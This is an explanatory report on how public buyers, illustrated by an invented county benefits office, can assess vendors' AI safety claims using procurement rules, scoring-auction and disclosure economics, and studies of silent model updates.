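# How buyers can evaluate vendors' AI safety claims before contract award

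## AI safety claims and how a contract is awarded

A safety claim is a vendor's statement that its AI system will never or only rarely cause a named harm, or that a named safeguard works. Vendors make these claims in advertising, technical reports for new models, and contract bids. Public bodies read many of them because they buy most of their AI systems from private companies and, as *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) notes, rely largely on information from vendors when deciding what to buy. Hardly any bidder will describe its own product as unsafe, so the description alone gives a buyer little help in choosing and makes it difficult to score bids on safety rather than on good writing.

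In an invented example, a county benefits office wants an assistant that answers claimants' questions about who qualifies, which papers to send and when an appeal is due. The assistant would be built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the office expects to pay about $1 million a year. A claimant who gets the wrong appeal date may lose several months' income. Three companies bid. Bidder A's proposal is polished but contains little evidence. Bidder B's is plainly written and includes results from tests that others could repeat. Bidder C is a new firm with almost no track record.

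The sum is large but not unusual. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports a median value of about $1 million for more than 600 US state AI contracts. However, that figure covers the whole contract, while the invented county would spend as much every year.

### What vendors claim

The most familiar claims are about how the system behaves, usually given as a rate of errors or harmful outputs. A bidder might tell the county that its assistant gives a wrong answer about eligibility in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. The buyer can in principle check this number, but it means little until the buyer knows which questions the vendor asked, who decided what counted as wrong, and which version of the system answered. Vendors often leave out the version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall,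 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact version it tested in a form that customers can call. Even Anthropic gets only partial credit, because some of its figures come from internal versions.

Other claims concern safeguards, for example that a filter stops the assistant from disclosing one claimant's details to another. A demonstration can show that the filter exists, but not how often it fails, especially when somebody is trying to get around it. A vendor has no reason to include such attempts in a demonstration. Safeguards are also specific to each installation. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not apply the same filtering. A test result from one host therefore may not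 hold on the other.

The company also makes claims about how it is run, such as that it has a responsible-AI policy, trains its engineers, and holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The county can confirm most of this in an afternoon. It cannot easily establish whether any of it affects the answers claimants get, since a company may follow all its procedures and still ship an assistant that confuses two deadlines.

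A vendor may also promise how it will respond to failures, for example by reporting a serious error within a day and restoring the previous version while it looks for the cause. No test before award can confirm that the vendor will keep such a promise. Past conduct is some guide, though the evidence is limited. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, compared the notice that model providers say they give before retiring a model with the notice they actually gave. In the only two cases that allowed a comparison, one at OpenAI and one at Mistral, customers got three months' notice instead of the stated six. OpenAI's policy permits shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, although the company gave no reason in this instance.

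### Why buyers cannot easily check

A vendor has its system's poor test results as well as the ones in the brochure, along with other customers' complaints and a list of faults its engineers have not yet fixed, while the buyer sees only a selection of this evidence. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes public purchasers who often lack the capacity to evaluate a system or negotiate with a large technology firm, and vendors who invoke trade secrecy to avoid disclosing their training data and decision logic. Kim and Kesari, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, find a similar problem in US states, where a standard review covers cost, qualifications and legal compliance but officials typically lack the capacity to assess what an algorithm might do wrong.

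Guidance has not filled the gap, at least in England. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy relevant to local government and found no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents contained more than 50 terms related to societal benefit, 14 of them about fairness, and used some interchangeably. The review predates the UK's current procurement regime, which took effect in February 2025.

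Hiring an expert would help with all this, but it would not stop the system from changing after the sale. In September 2025, Facchini gave four language models the same startup pitch, varying only the founder's name and university, and asked each whether to invest and how much. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to about €13,000. Every model in the study, old or new, favoured those founders, but the earlier measurements were out of date. In DeepSeek's replacement model, the preference now mostly affected whether to invest at all, so a check on the sums given to funded founders would have missed it.

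This evidence covers only one task, and Facchini cannot say why GPT-4.1 changed. But none of the providers' public terms guaranteed a stable model, and the stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from zero to six months. Large customers may negotiate stricter terms.

A claim can also be true in general but false for the county. When Facchini changed only the startup's industry in the pitch, the elite-university premium within a single model varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 for five of the six models. Every model saw the pitches in the same order, so some of that variation may come from changes during the run. A benefits assistant will receive more varied inputs than that, from people who write in a second language, half-remember a letter, or ask about a local rule that no general test includes. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient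 Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) requires US federal agencies that run independent evaluations to use data they have defined themselves. The data should be as close as possible to what the system will receive in use, and the vendor should not have access to it.

A vendor may not control the model that its safety claims depend on. Many companies that sell assistants rent the underlying model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google and add their own instructions, documents and interface. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that the provider can update the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), its safety policies and the infrastructure it runs on without changing the address to which the vendor's software sends requests. In October 2026, for instance, Google began sending requests for one of its Gemini models to a newer version. Google disclosed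 this in a changelog, Facchini reports, but a customer who looked only at the model's responses would not have learned of it.

The vendor cannot easily check its own claim, either. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now in use is the one in the safety report. Six of the nine have terms that restrict benchmarking outright or could plausibly have that effect. Identifying versions is technically possible, since one hosting company, Replicate, already labels each version with a code computed from its contents. Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, and a vendor with a private agreement may get more. Still, a bidder in the county's competition could know far more than the county and not know whether its own claim is true.

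### From market research to performance

A public purchase begins with market research. The county works out what it needs and which harms worry it most, then looks at what is on sale. It can talk to vendors fairly freely at this point. It can circulate draft requirements or issue a request for information, which asks companies about prices and capabilities without inviting bids. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) for US federal purchases, responses to such a request are not offers and an agency cannot accept them to form a contract. The Executive Office of the President also wants agencies to seek demonstrations at this stage, under conditions close to real use. For the county, that would mean a demonstration that uses claimants' questions rather than the vendor's.

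The buyer then issues a solicitation, a document that states what it wants and how it will judge bids. Americans often call this a request for proposals, and the British call it an invitation to tender. It contains the evaluation factors, the published criteria for judging bids, such as safety, function or price. It may also contain pass/fail requirements, which are minimums a bid must meet to be considered and which earn no points. For example, the county might make a basic privacy standard pass/fail and score the accuracy of answers.

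Vendors then submit their bids by a deadline, and the county's evaluators score them. Evaluating bids and choosing the winner is called source selection, and it comes in several types that differ mainly in how much weight price gets relative to quality. Evaluators can ask a bidder to clear up an ambiguity, but under *FAR Overhaul*, the bidder cannot use that clarification to revise its proposal or correct a material omission. If the buyer has chosen to negotiate, the bidders still in contention can revise their proposals.

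One official makes the award and must record the reasons for it, including any decision to pay more for a better proposal. Losing bidders can ask for a debriefing or lodge a formal protest if they think the buyer broke the rules. Evaluators therefore need scores they can explain to a losing bidder and its lawyers.

Performance is the last and longest stage. The vendor runs the assistant, real claimants use it, and the provider of the underlying model may replace that model. The Executive Office of the President requires federal contracts for AI to let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. A buyer that left this right out of the contract has to ask the vendor for it as a favour or pay for it.

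### Equal treatment and published criteria

At all these stages, the law requires the buyer to treat bidders equally and to judge bids only on the criteria it has published.

US federal rules bar officials from favouring one bidder over another and from revealing a bidder's technical solution or other intellectual property to its rivals. Section 12 of the UK's Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement also requires equal treatment without discrimination. US counties buy under state and local law, not the federal regulation, but those laws commonly contain the same rules.

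The invented county therefore cannot take bidder A's word because the firm is well known while putting bidder C through a hard test because it is not. If B answers a set of claimants' questions in front of the evaluators, A and C should answer the same questions under the same conditions. The rule does not require identical treatment at every stage, since *FAR Overhaul* allows an official to seek clarifications from one bidder without seeking them from all, and to fit negotiations to the weaknesses of each proposal.

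The rule on published criteria is the more restrictive one for a buyer who cares about safety. US agencies must state in the solicitation every factor that will affect the award, with its relative importance, and then evaluate bids "solely" on those factors. The regulation is being rewritten, but the rewrite changes little on this point. According to the law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all agencies have adopted the new text through temporary deviations, while the formal proposal for this part dates only from September 2026 and has no date for a final version. The codified rule, *15.305 Proposal evaluation* (2026), also uses the word "solely". The statutes behind both versions, as quoted by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, require agencies to choose a winner "considering only cost or price and the other factors included in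 the solicitation", so officials cannot remove that duty by redrafting the regulation.

The UK and the EU have similar rules. British authorities award contracts to the "most advantageous tender". According to Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023*, the Act regulates both the award criteria and the method of assessing bids against them. An authority that uses more than one criterion must state their relative importance, as percentages, as a ranking or in some other way. EU authorities must also publish their criteria, normally with the weight of each.

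Suppose the county asks bidders only to describe their approach to safety, and Bidder A does this very well in an essay. Bidder B's test results may earn little extra because the county never said results would count, and an evaluator who distrusts A's essay needs a published factor under which to mark it down. Before the deadline, the county can still change its criteria by sending an amendment to everyone who received the solicitation. Changing them is harder once bids are in. Under the federal text, the contracting officer must then send the amendment to every bidder not yet eliminated, and must cancel the competition and start again if the change is so substantial that other companies would probably have bid if they had known about it. The county therefore has to decide what will count as evidence of safety before it reads any bids.

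## Why bidders gain from polished safety narratives

Once a buyer publishes its criteria, each bidder can work out which improvements to its bid will earn the most points for the money. Economists analyse this as a scoring auction, in which the bid with the best combined score for quality and price wins. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) models government purchases in which firms bid on both quality and price, and the buyer ranks the bids using a scoring rule it designs. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) lets firms' costs differ in several ways at once, so the cheapest supplier of a basic product may not be the cheapest at improving it.

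US highway authorities use scoring auctions for large road projects. They add a charge to each bid price for every day the work will take, based on the time drivers lose. By 2003, 38 states were doing this. Anyone can count the days once the road reopens, but the safety of a benefits assistant is much harder to measure.

In Asker and Cantillon's model, a bidder first chooses the quality whose value in the score most exceeds its cost, then sets its price to reach the total score it needs to win. Tougher competition lowers the price but doesn't change the quality. A bidder's advantage, which Asker and Cantillon call its "pseudotype", is the largest gap it can achieve between the score value of its quality and the cost of providing it. In a second-score auction, where the winner only has to match the runner-up's score, the bidder with the largest advantage wins.

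### A worked example with safety and polish

Suppose the county's evaluators respond to two features of a bid: q, the real safety of the assistant, and a, the polish of the proposal. The score is

αq + βa − price

where α is what an extra unit of safety earns and β is what an extra unit of polish earns. Neither number appears in the solicitation, which might simply give safety 30 points out of 100. α and β describe how the evaluators hand those points out.

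Safety costs a bidder θq²/2 and polish costs it κa²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. A high θ means that the firm finds safety expensive, and a high κ means that it finds good writing expensive. To reach a required score s, the bidder can charge αq + βa − s. Its profit is therefore

αq + βa − s − θq²/2 − κa²/2

One more unit of safety brings in α and costs θq, so the bidder stops at q = α/θ. The same reasoning gives a = β/κ. Putting both back into the formula and leaving out s gives the bidder's advantage:

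α²/(2θ) + β²/(2κ)

Let α = 1 and β = 2. Bidder A writes well but finds safety expensive (θ = 4, κ = 0.5), while bidder B is good at safety but writes poorly (θ = 1, κ = 2). The table also shows the results if polish earns nothing.

| Bidder | Points for polish | Safety (q) | Polish (a) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | β = 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.125 |
| B | β = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A | β = 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
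| B | β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the buyer awards points for polish, firm A outscores firm B 4.125 to 1.5, although firm B offers four times as much safety. When the buyer awards no points for polish, firm B wins 0.5 to 0.125. Each firm offers the same amount of safety in both cases.

The county also pays for the polish. Assume the award uses the second-score format and each price is what the firm charges on top of an identical basic assistant. With β = 2, A has to match a score of only 1.5, so it can charge 6.75 for its 0.25 units of safety. With β = 0, B charges 0.875 for a full unit. If a unit of safety is worth 1 to the county and polish is worth nothing, the county loses 6.5 with β = 2 and gains 0.125 with β = 0. These figures depend on the invented costs, and β = 2 is a strong assumption. But A wins whenever β is above about 0.71, so polish can decide the award even if a unit of polish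 adds less to the score than a unit of safety.

The county does better to change what earns safety points, so that α rises and β falls, than to give safety more points. If the evaluators keep reading bids as before, doubling the weight of the safety factor doubles both α and β. Both firms then offer twice as much safety, which is a real gain, but A's lead grows from 2.625 to 10.5. Che gives a separate reason not to add too many points. A buyer that can commit to a scoring rule does best by rewarding quality somewhat less than the buyer values it, because a generous reward also lets the firms that produce quality cheaply keep more profit.

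Asker and Cantillon show that, in theory, scoring auctions leave the buyer better off than a contest on price alone with minimum quality standards. Their *Procurement when price and quality matter* (2010) finds that scoring auctions also usually do better than bargaining. But a price contest with minimum standards can be better for the buyer when the score rewards something the buyer does not want. Suppose the county could verify a minimum of 0.5 units of safety and then chose on price. A would need 0.5 to cover its costs and B only 0.125, so B would win at a price of 0.5 and the county would break even. That is slightly worse than a scoring auction without points for polish, and far better than one that A wins on its writing.

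The model leaves out a good deal. In it, only the winner pays for polish, whereas real bidders pay their proposal writers whether they win or lose, and a firm with poor chances may spend less on them. Clear writing may also be useful to the county if firms that can explain their safeguards are better at running them. The evaluators in the model see enough of q to reward it, but real evaluators may have only the text. The model also assumes that the winner delivers the safety it offered.

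### Low bids that do not hold

Even the price, the easiest part of a bid to compare, may change after award. In *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, Decarolis (2013) studied a change in how the municipality and the county of Turin awarded public works contracts. Before 2003, both used average-bid auctions, in which a formula discards the largest discounts as too good to be true and the highest remaining discount wins. After a collusion case was exposed, they switched to first-price auctions, in which the lowest price wins unless officials judge it unreliable. The central government challenged the switch in court, which kept other administrations from following. Decarolis could therefore compare Turin with similar administrations in northern Italy, using contracts from 2000 to 2006, mostly for simple roadworks.

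In the municipality, winning discounts grew by 12 to 14% of the reserve price (the most the administration was willing to pay). But cost overruns also grew, by 4 to 7% of the reserve price, and delays grew by 19 to 39% of the contract period. Decarolis writes in the abstract that renegotiation wiped out at least half of the savings from lower bids, but in the detailed estimates for the municipality, the loss is between a third and a half. Turin's final cost still fell by about 8% of the reserve price. The evidence on overruns and delays is weaker than the evidence on prices, and it loses statistical significance under some of Decarolis's checks.

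One explanation is that some bidders would lose less than others by breaking their word. A firm with little to lose can offer a price that covers its costs only if everything goes well, then ask for more money or abandon the contract if it doesn't. More careful firms have to cut their prices to compete. The same logic should apply to safety claims, although Decarolis did not study claims about quality. If bidder A expects the county never to measure the assistant's error rate, it can promise one wrong answer in a thousand. A rival that promises one in a hundred because it intends to keep its promise will score lower.

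Screening seems to have helped. After the change, the county of Turin took 35 to 59 days longer to award contracts, compared with 24 to 34 days longer in the municipality. Decarolis uses this time as a rough measure of screening, in which engineers examine bids and ask firms to justify them. Discounts in the county rose by only about 8% of the reserve price, so it gave up roughly a third of the initial savings. In return, its increases in overruns and delays were about a third as large as the municipality's and were not statistically significant. Screening may not be the whole explanation, because the comparison covers only two administrations, and the county also had a smaller budget and cared more about roads, one of its few main responsibilities.

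The screening was fairly cheap. Decarolis estimates that two engineers working for 58 days would cost about €19,000, compared with savings of €80,000 to €100,000 on a contract. But when a later reform made first-price auctions compulsory for larger contracts, small administrations complained that they did not have the staff to screen bids. Decarolis recommends sharing that work across a county or region. A benefits office with no machine-learning specialist has much the same problem when it evaluates vendors' AI safety claims.

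Returning to the average-bid formula would avoid the need to screen, but it makes the award something of a lottery. *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2017) finds it typically less efficient than a first-price auction with screening. A buyer can also make a firm's record count towards its next contract. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studies an experiment in which an Italian company did this.

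### When silence gives a vendor away

Buyers would need to do less screening if vendors revealed their own weaknesses, and economic theory predicts that vendors will do so under certain conditions. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Sellers know that buyers think this way, so they do best to state the true number.

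The same reasoning could apply to error rates. Suppose each of the county's bidders had run the same test and the county could check the results. The bidder with the lowest error rate would publish it. The next best would then publish its own rate, because the county would otherwise assume it was one of the worse bidders, and so on down the list. Only the worst bidder would have nothing to gain from publishing, and the county would learn as much from its silence as from a published rate.

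*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) includes a model in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and reads every report with that in mind. If the buyer can also detect when the salesman is withholding something, full disclosure is the only stable outcome. In effect, this result requires the buyer to be able to verify the salesman's claim that he has reported everything he knows, as well as the facts he reports.

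Few purchases of AI systems meet these conditions. Many safety claims are too vague to verify. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because nobody has said what "best" means. "Industry-leading safeguards" is vague in the same way. Nobody can prove that a bidder who writes this is lying, and the county cannot infer a minimum from it, as it could from "at least six apples".

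The county also may not know whether a silent bidder has anything to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests sometimes produce no clear result. A seller who knows the product is bad can then keep quiet and pass for one whose tests were inconclusive, so the buyer overrates the product. Bidder C, the new firm, may have no results because it has not had time to produce them, but an established firm that ran the tests and failed can look the same on paper. To tell them apart, the county would have to ask each bidder which tests it has run and be able to check the answer.

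Evaluators also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in fewer facts than the salesman has, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer allows for this by assuming that the facts left out are no better than the worst one reported. A page limit on proposals has a similar effect. If bidder A has run 40 tests and there is room for five, the county should expect to read the best five, and it can infer little about the other 35 from their average.

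The buyer in the theory can also assume the worst whenever a seller is silent. A public evaluator must keep to the published factors, so the county can penalize silence only if the solicitation asks for particular results and states how evaluators will score a bid that omits them.

When quality is too costly to describe or check, Grossman suggests a warranty against an event the buyer can observe. A car buyer may not be able to judge how well a car is built but will notice a breakdown. A seller of good cars can guarantee against breakdowns cheaply, so buyers can reasonably suspect a seller who refuses. For the county, the event might be a wrong appeal date that a caseworker later finds. The argument is weaker if the buyer can also cause the failure, since Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the quality of what the seller provides. For example, an assistant may give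 the wrong date because the county supplied an old version of its rules.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

In another possible outcome of Milgrom's model, the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman provides nothing useful. Milgrom rejects this outcome as unnatural because a buyer who has precise, truthful information has no good reason to ignore it. Ignoring the salesman's statements is much more reasonable when the buyer can't verify them.

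Economists call such statements cheap talk, and the standard theory comes from a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In their model, a speaker knows something the listener does not and can say anything without penalty. The speaker may still convey some information if the two want similar things. For example, an adviser who wants a slightly larger budget than the manager does can credibly call the need "high" or "low", but cannot credibly give an exact figure, because the manager would expect it to be inflated. As their interests diverge, the messages become less precise and eventually convey no information.

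A bidder and a buyer are close to that extreme on safety scores, because the bidder wants more points whatever the truth about its product. If "our assistant gives wrong answers in fewer than 1% of conversations" earns points and nobody will ever check it, then A, B and C all have reason to write it, and an evaluator learns nothing from it. Misstatements in a bid can carry legal penalties, but a penalty deters only if the county can later show that the statement was false, which is hard when the bidder never specified which conversations the 1% refers to.

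### What happened when writing became cheap

Even an unverifiable proposal can be informative if it takes effort to write and better firms find that effort easier or more worthwhile. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get. A carefully tailored bid might work in the same way. But in the worked example, the firm that is worse at safety is the better writer, so judging the bids by their polish would mislead the buyer.

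Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether applications still carry this kind of information now that AI can write them. They used data from Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs, most worth $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded the proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned how well the proposal fitted the job and counted double, and the other four covered qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. Galdin and Silbert also used the platform's click data to measure how long each freelancer spent on an application.

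Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the last months of the sample, that figure had fallen to $14.85. Employers had good reason to care less about these scores. In the earlier period, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal scored higher, and hired freelancers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the scores no longer predicted that outcome, although time spent on the application still did. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

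Proposal grades varied more after ChatGPT than before. Proposals from the AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Employers could still tell a better proposal from a worse one, but they could no longer infer much about the freelancer from the difference.

To estimate how this might affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and simulated it without any written signals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These are not observed hiring rates, and they assume that proposals become completely uninformative. Employers as a group gained slightly, by less than 1%, because wages fell by about 5%, which made up for hiring less able freelancers. That gain would be less reassuring in the county's case, where the office might pay less while claimants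 are harmed by wrong answers.

Freelancers spent an average of less than two minutes on a proposal for a $100 coding job, so the results do not directly apply to a bid that a team spends weeks writing. But the earlier period is relevant to such bids because employers then favored proposals that fitted the job, while grades for general quality, such as clean English and a professional tone, had no clear effect on hiring. A bid that discusses the county's appeal rules may once have shown that somebody at the firm had read them, but a language model can now produce that discussion from the solicitation in seconds.

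AI tools could even help bidder B if they let both A and B reach the maximum polish score at no cost. Polish would then add the same amount to each bid, and B would win on safety by 0.5 to 0.125, as it did when polish earned nothing. This works only if the evaluators can see q. If they have to infer safety from the text and both texts are equally good, they can compare the bids only on price.

Employers on Freelancer.com could give less weight to good writing over time. Before ChatGPT, scoring three points higher on a proposal raised a freelancer's chance of being hired by 30 to 40%. After the platform introduced its own tool, the increase fell to about 10%. The county's evaluators cannot make the same adjustment if the solicitation awards points for good writing, even when they suspect that a language model wrote every bid.

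## Choosing the buying route and the evaluators

Removing the points for good writing from a solicitation does not help much if evaluators still see only written responses. The buying route determines whether bidders compete at all and whether officials can also question them or watch their systems work. The panel also needs someone who can tell whether an answer is correct, not just well written.

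### AI that arrives without a competition

Some AI tools never go through source selection. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities. The employees described tools that cost too little to require competitive bidding, tools that vendors supplied free or as a pilot, and AI features that appeared in software the city already had. Nineteen interviews are too few to estimate what share of city AI comes through these routes.

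A tool that arrives this way is not judged against published criteria or rival bids, and it may bypass any AI review that the city has attached to its solicitations. The city also loses bargaining power, because a vendor that already has a contract lacks a bidder's incentive to hand over its test results.

The invented benefits office could easily end up with an assistant that no one has reviewed for safety. Its $1 million assistant is far too expensive for a purchasing card, but the company that supplies its case-management software might switch on a similar one under the existing licence. A free pilot can have much the same effect if caseworkers come to rely on it and the office then asks only that vendor for a price. The county could require a safety sign-off before anyone turns on an AI feature that answers claimants, whatever it costs, because a free assistant can give out a wrong appeal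 date as easily as an expensive one.

### Four approaches in the US rules

US federal agencies that negotiate contracts follow Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (Koses, 2025) sets out a rewrite of Part 15 for staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. The rewrite keeps two established approaches for choosing a vendor, tradeoff and lowest price technically acceptable, and adds two more. State laws often allow counties similar choices.

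In a tradeoff, evaluators weigh differences in price against differences in everything else, and they may pay more for a better bid. The *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Companion*, the guide to the rewritten rules, lists three versions, in which the other factors count for significantly less than price, about the same, or significantly more. The approach suits the county because its bidders probably differ in safety by amounts worth paying for. It fails when evaluators have only the bidders' text to judge, because the county then pays extra for better text, which may not mean a safer product. Somebody must also explain why bidder B's test results justify, say, another $80,000 a year. Officials who cannot do that may choose the lower price instead.

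Under the lowest-price approach, the buyer sets minimum requirements and takes the cheapest bid that meets them. The guide recommends this for well-established technology, where quality above the industry standard makes little difference. A US statute requires civilian agencies to avoid the approach as far as practicable when they are mainly buying information technology services. It could still suit a tool that transcribes internal meetings, if the county can check the error rate itself and would gain little from a lower one. When a buyer cannot measure what it cares about, it tends to require a certificate instead. The cheapest firm with the certificate then wins, and Bidder C might be eliminated before anyone has examined its assistant.

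The third approach is called "highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price". Evaluators rank the bids without considering price, then check only the top bidder's price. The buyer can also announce a fixed price and let firms compete on what they will supply for it. According to the guide, this works when the buyer understands the technology well enough to trust its own cost estimate, so it does not suit many benefits offices.

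It also makes poor evaluation more harmful. Suppose the firms have the invented costs from the earlier worked example, the price is fixed at 1 above that of the basic assistant, and each firm spends all of that extra 1 on its bid. If a unit of polish scores twice as much as a unit of safety, bidder A wins and supplies 0.12 units of safety. If polish scores nothing, bidder B wins and supplies 1.41 units.

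In a phased acquisition, the buyer purchases the work in steps. *Subpart 1817.70—Phased Acquisition*, part of NASA's purchasing rules, defines down-selection as choosing contractors for later phases from those that worked on the preceding one. The county could pay all three bidders for a six-week trial and give the main contract to the firm whose assistant did best. The trials would provide evidence that no proposal can contain and give bidder C a chance to build a record. But the county would pay for three trials and wait months for its assistant. A firm may also put its best engineers on the trial and move them elsewhere afterwards.

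A phased evaluation is cheaper. All bidders for a single contract first answer some of the evaluation factors, and a smaller group then answers the rest. The *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Companion* describes a firm version, which eliminates the weaker bidders, and an advisory version, in which the buyer tells them that they are unlikely to win, and why, but lets them continue. According to the guide, an advisory cut gives no grounds for protest because it eliminates nobody. The order of the factors strongly affects who continues. If the first phase is an essay, A will probably go through and B may not. An advisory cut based on existing test results would favour B, while C could still continue at its own expense and show what its assistant can do.

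### Presentations and negotiations

Either kind of phasing leaves time for the county to meet the bidders. The same guide recommends oral presentations and product demonstrations, partly because they show what a firm can do without its proposal writers or AI tools. It suggests holding them late, when few bidders remain, and treating them as a separate evaluation factor. In its example, bidders submit at most ten slides 48 hours ahead, and the slides are not scored.

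Spoken answers can be as polished as written ones, and a company can send its best salesperson. The county would learn more by insisting on meeting the people who will run the assistant and asking them about the assistant's last serious mistake and how they found it. A demonstration using the county's own questions is even harder to rehearse.

Officials may also want to talk with bidders so that they improve their offers. US rules used to call these exchanges "discussions". Edwards writes in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* that, in practice, officials learned to tell a bidder what was wrong with its proposal but not how to fix it. The rewritten rules call the exchanges "negotiations". The contracting officer must negotiate with every responsible bidder in the competitive range, the group still in contention, and must at least point out deficiencies and significant weaknesses.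 The officer can then go further with one bidder without doing the same for the others. Koses explains that the range now consists of the proposals "best suited for further negotiation", whereas it used to consist of all the most highly rated ones.

This could make the problem of polish worse. If an official tells bidder A that its proposal says too little about wrong appeal dates, A can submit three polished pages on them. Edwards and Nash (2026), in *FAR Part 15 Is (Almost) Overhauled*, suggest a helpful distinction between a proposal's promises, which will bind the winner, and its information, which binds nobody. They want solicitations to separate the two and officials to negotiate only over promises. If the buyer asks for a description of the firm's "approach" but will not put it in the contract, the description tests the firm's understanding, and the firm should get no chance to revise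 it. Nash adds that officials should be free to negotiate to turn an approach into a promise.

In the county's case, A's essay on its safety culture would stay as A first wrote it. A claim that fewer than 1% of eligibility answers are wrong would belong in the offer, where the county can negotiate how to measure the error rate and what A owes if the rate is higher than claimed. If A makes the claim in the essay but will not move it into the offer, the evaluators have some reason to doubt it.

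Real negotiation takes time and skill. For a complex purchase, Edwards recommends keeping no more than three bidders in the competitive range, and suspects that few contracting officers have much experience negotiating complex terms. Edwards also calls the current official guides "practically useless", which seems harsh on their advice about demonstrations.

A bidder may also have a good safety idea that the buyer wants from every bidder. Suppose B's assistant always repeats the appeal date in the claimant's letter instead of calculating one. The county cannot reveal B's design to A and C, but it can amend the solicitation to invite any design that makes wrong dates less likely. The *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Companion* gives a similar example from groundskeeping, where one firm offers electric mowers and the agency then asks all bidders for greener approaches without mentioning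 mowers.

### The state of the US rewrite

GSA's temporary version of the new Part 15 took effect on 3 November 2025. The formal rulemaking began in June 2026, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) announced the first of three sets of proposed rules. Part 15 came in the September set, with comments due by 19 October. It is not on the SBA Office of Advocacy's list of the first set, which was open for comment until 23 July. The September set brought the total to eight of the 12 planned rulemakings, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. GSA has drafted separate rules for buying large language models, on which contractors could comment until 3 August, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*.

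Many AI purchases will fall outside Part 15 because agencies can no longer use its procedures for commercial products and services worth up to $9 million. A federal office that bought the county's assistant for five years would spend about $5 million, so it would normally request quotations under the simpler rules of Part 12. It would lose little, since the official guide says buyers can apply its newer evaluation techniques directly to such requests.

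Memo 25-22, which the Executive Office of the President issued in April 2025, applies to federal purchases of AI under either part. It also directs agencies to bring together acquisition, technical, legal and privacy staff early and have them draw up a first list of risks. Before the solicitation, agencies should determine whether the planned use is "high-impact", which roughly means that the system's output will be the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. High-impact uses carry extra duties, including testing before deployment. Under the memo, agencies comparing bids should also consider how hard it would be to leave the vendor later.

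The county's assistant would be a borderline case because it makes no decisions, but a claimant who believes a wrong date it gives can lose an appeal. The memo also relies on a statutory definition of an AI system that excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. That exclusion is sensible for spelling correction, but it also allows the kind of unreviewed feature that worried city employees.

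### Dialogue and elimination in the UK and EU

British authorities have more freedom to design a competition. Under section 20 of the Procurement Act 2023, they can use an open procedure, with a single round of bids, or a "competitive flexible procedure" that they design themselves. They can include negotiations and demonstrations and reduce the number of suppliers from round to round. An authority can also refine its award criteria during the competition if it said at the start that it might. It must do so before inviting final tenders, and section 24 prohibits any change that would have kept an eliminated supplier in the competition. If early demonstrations showed that wrong dates were much more common than wrong eligibility answers, a British benefits office could therefore give dates their own criterion.

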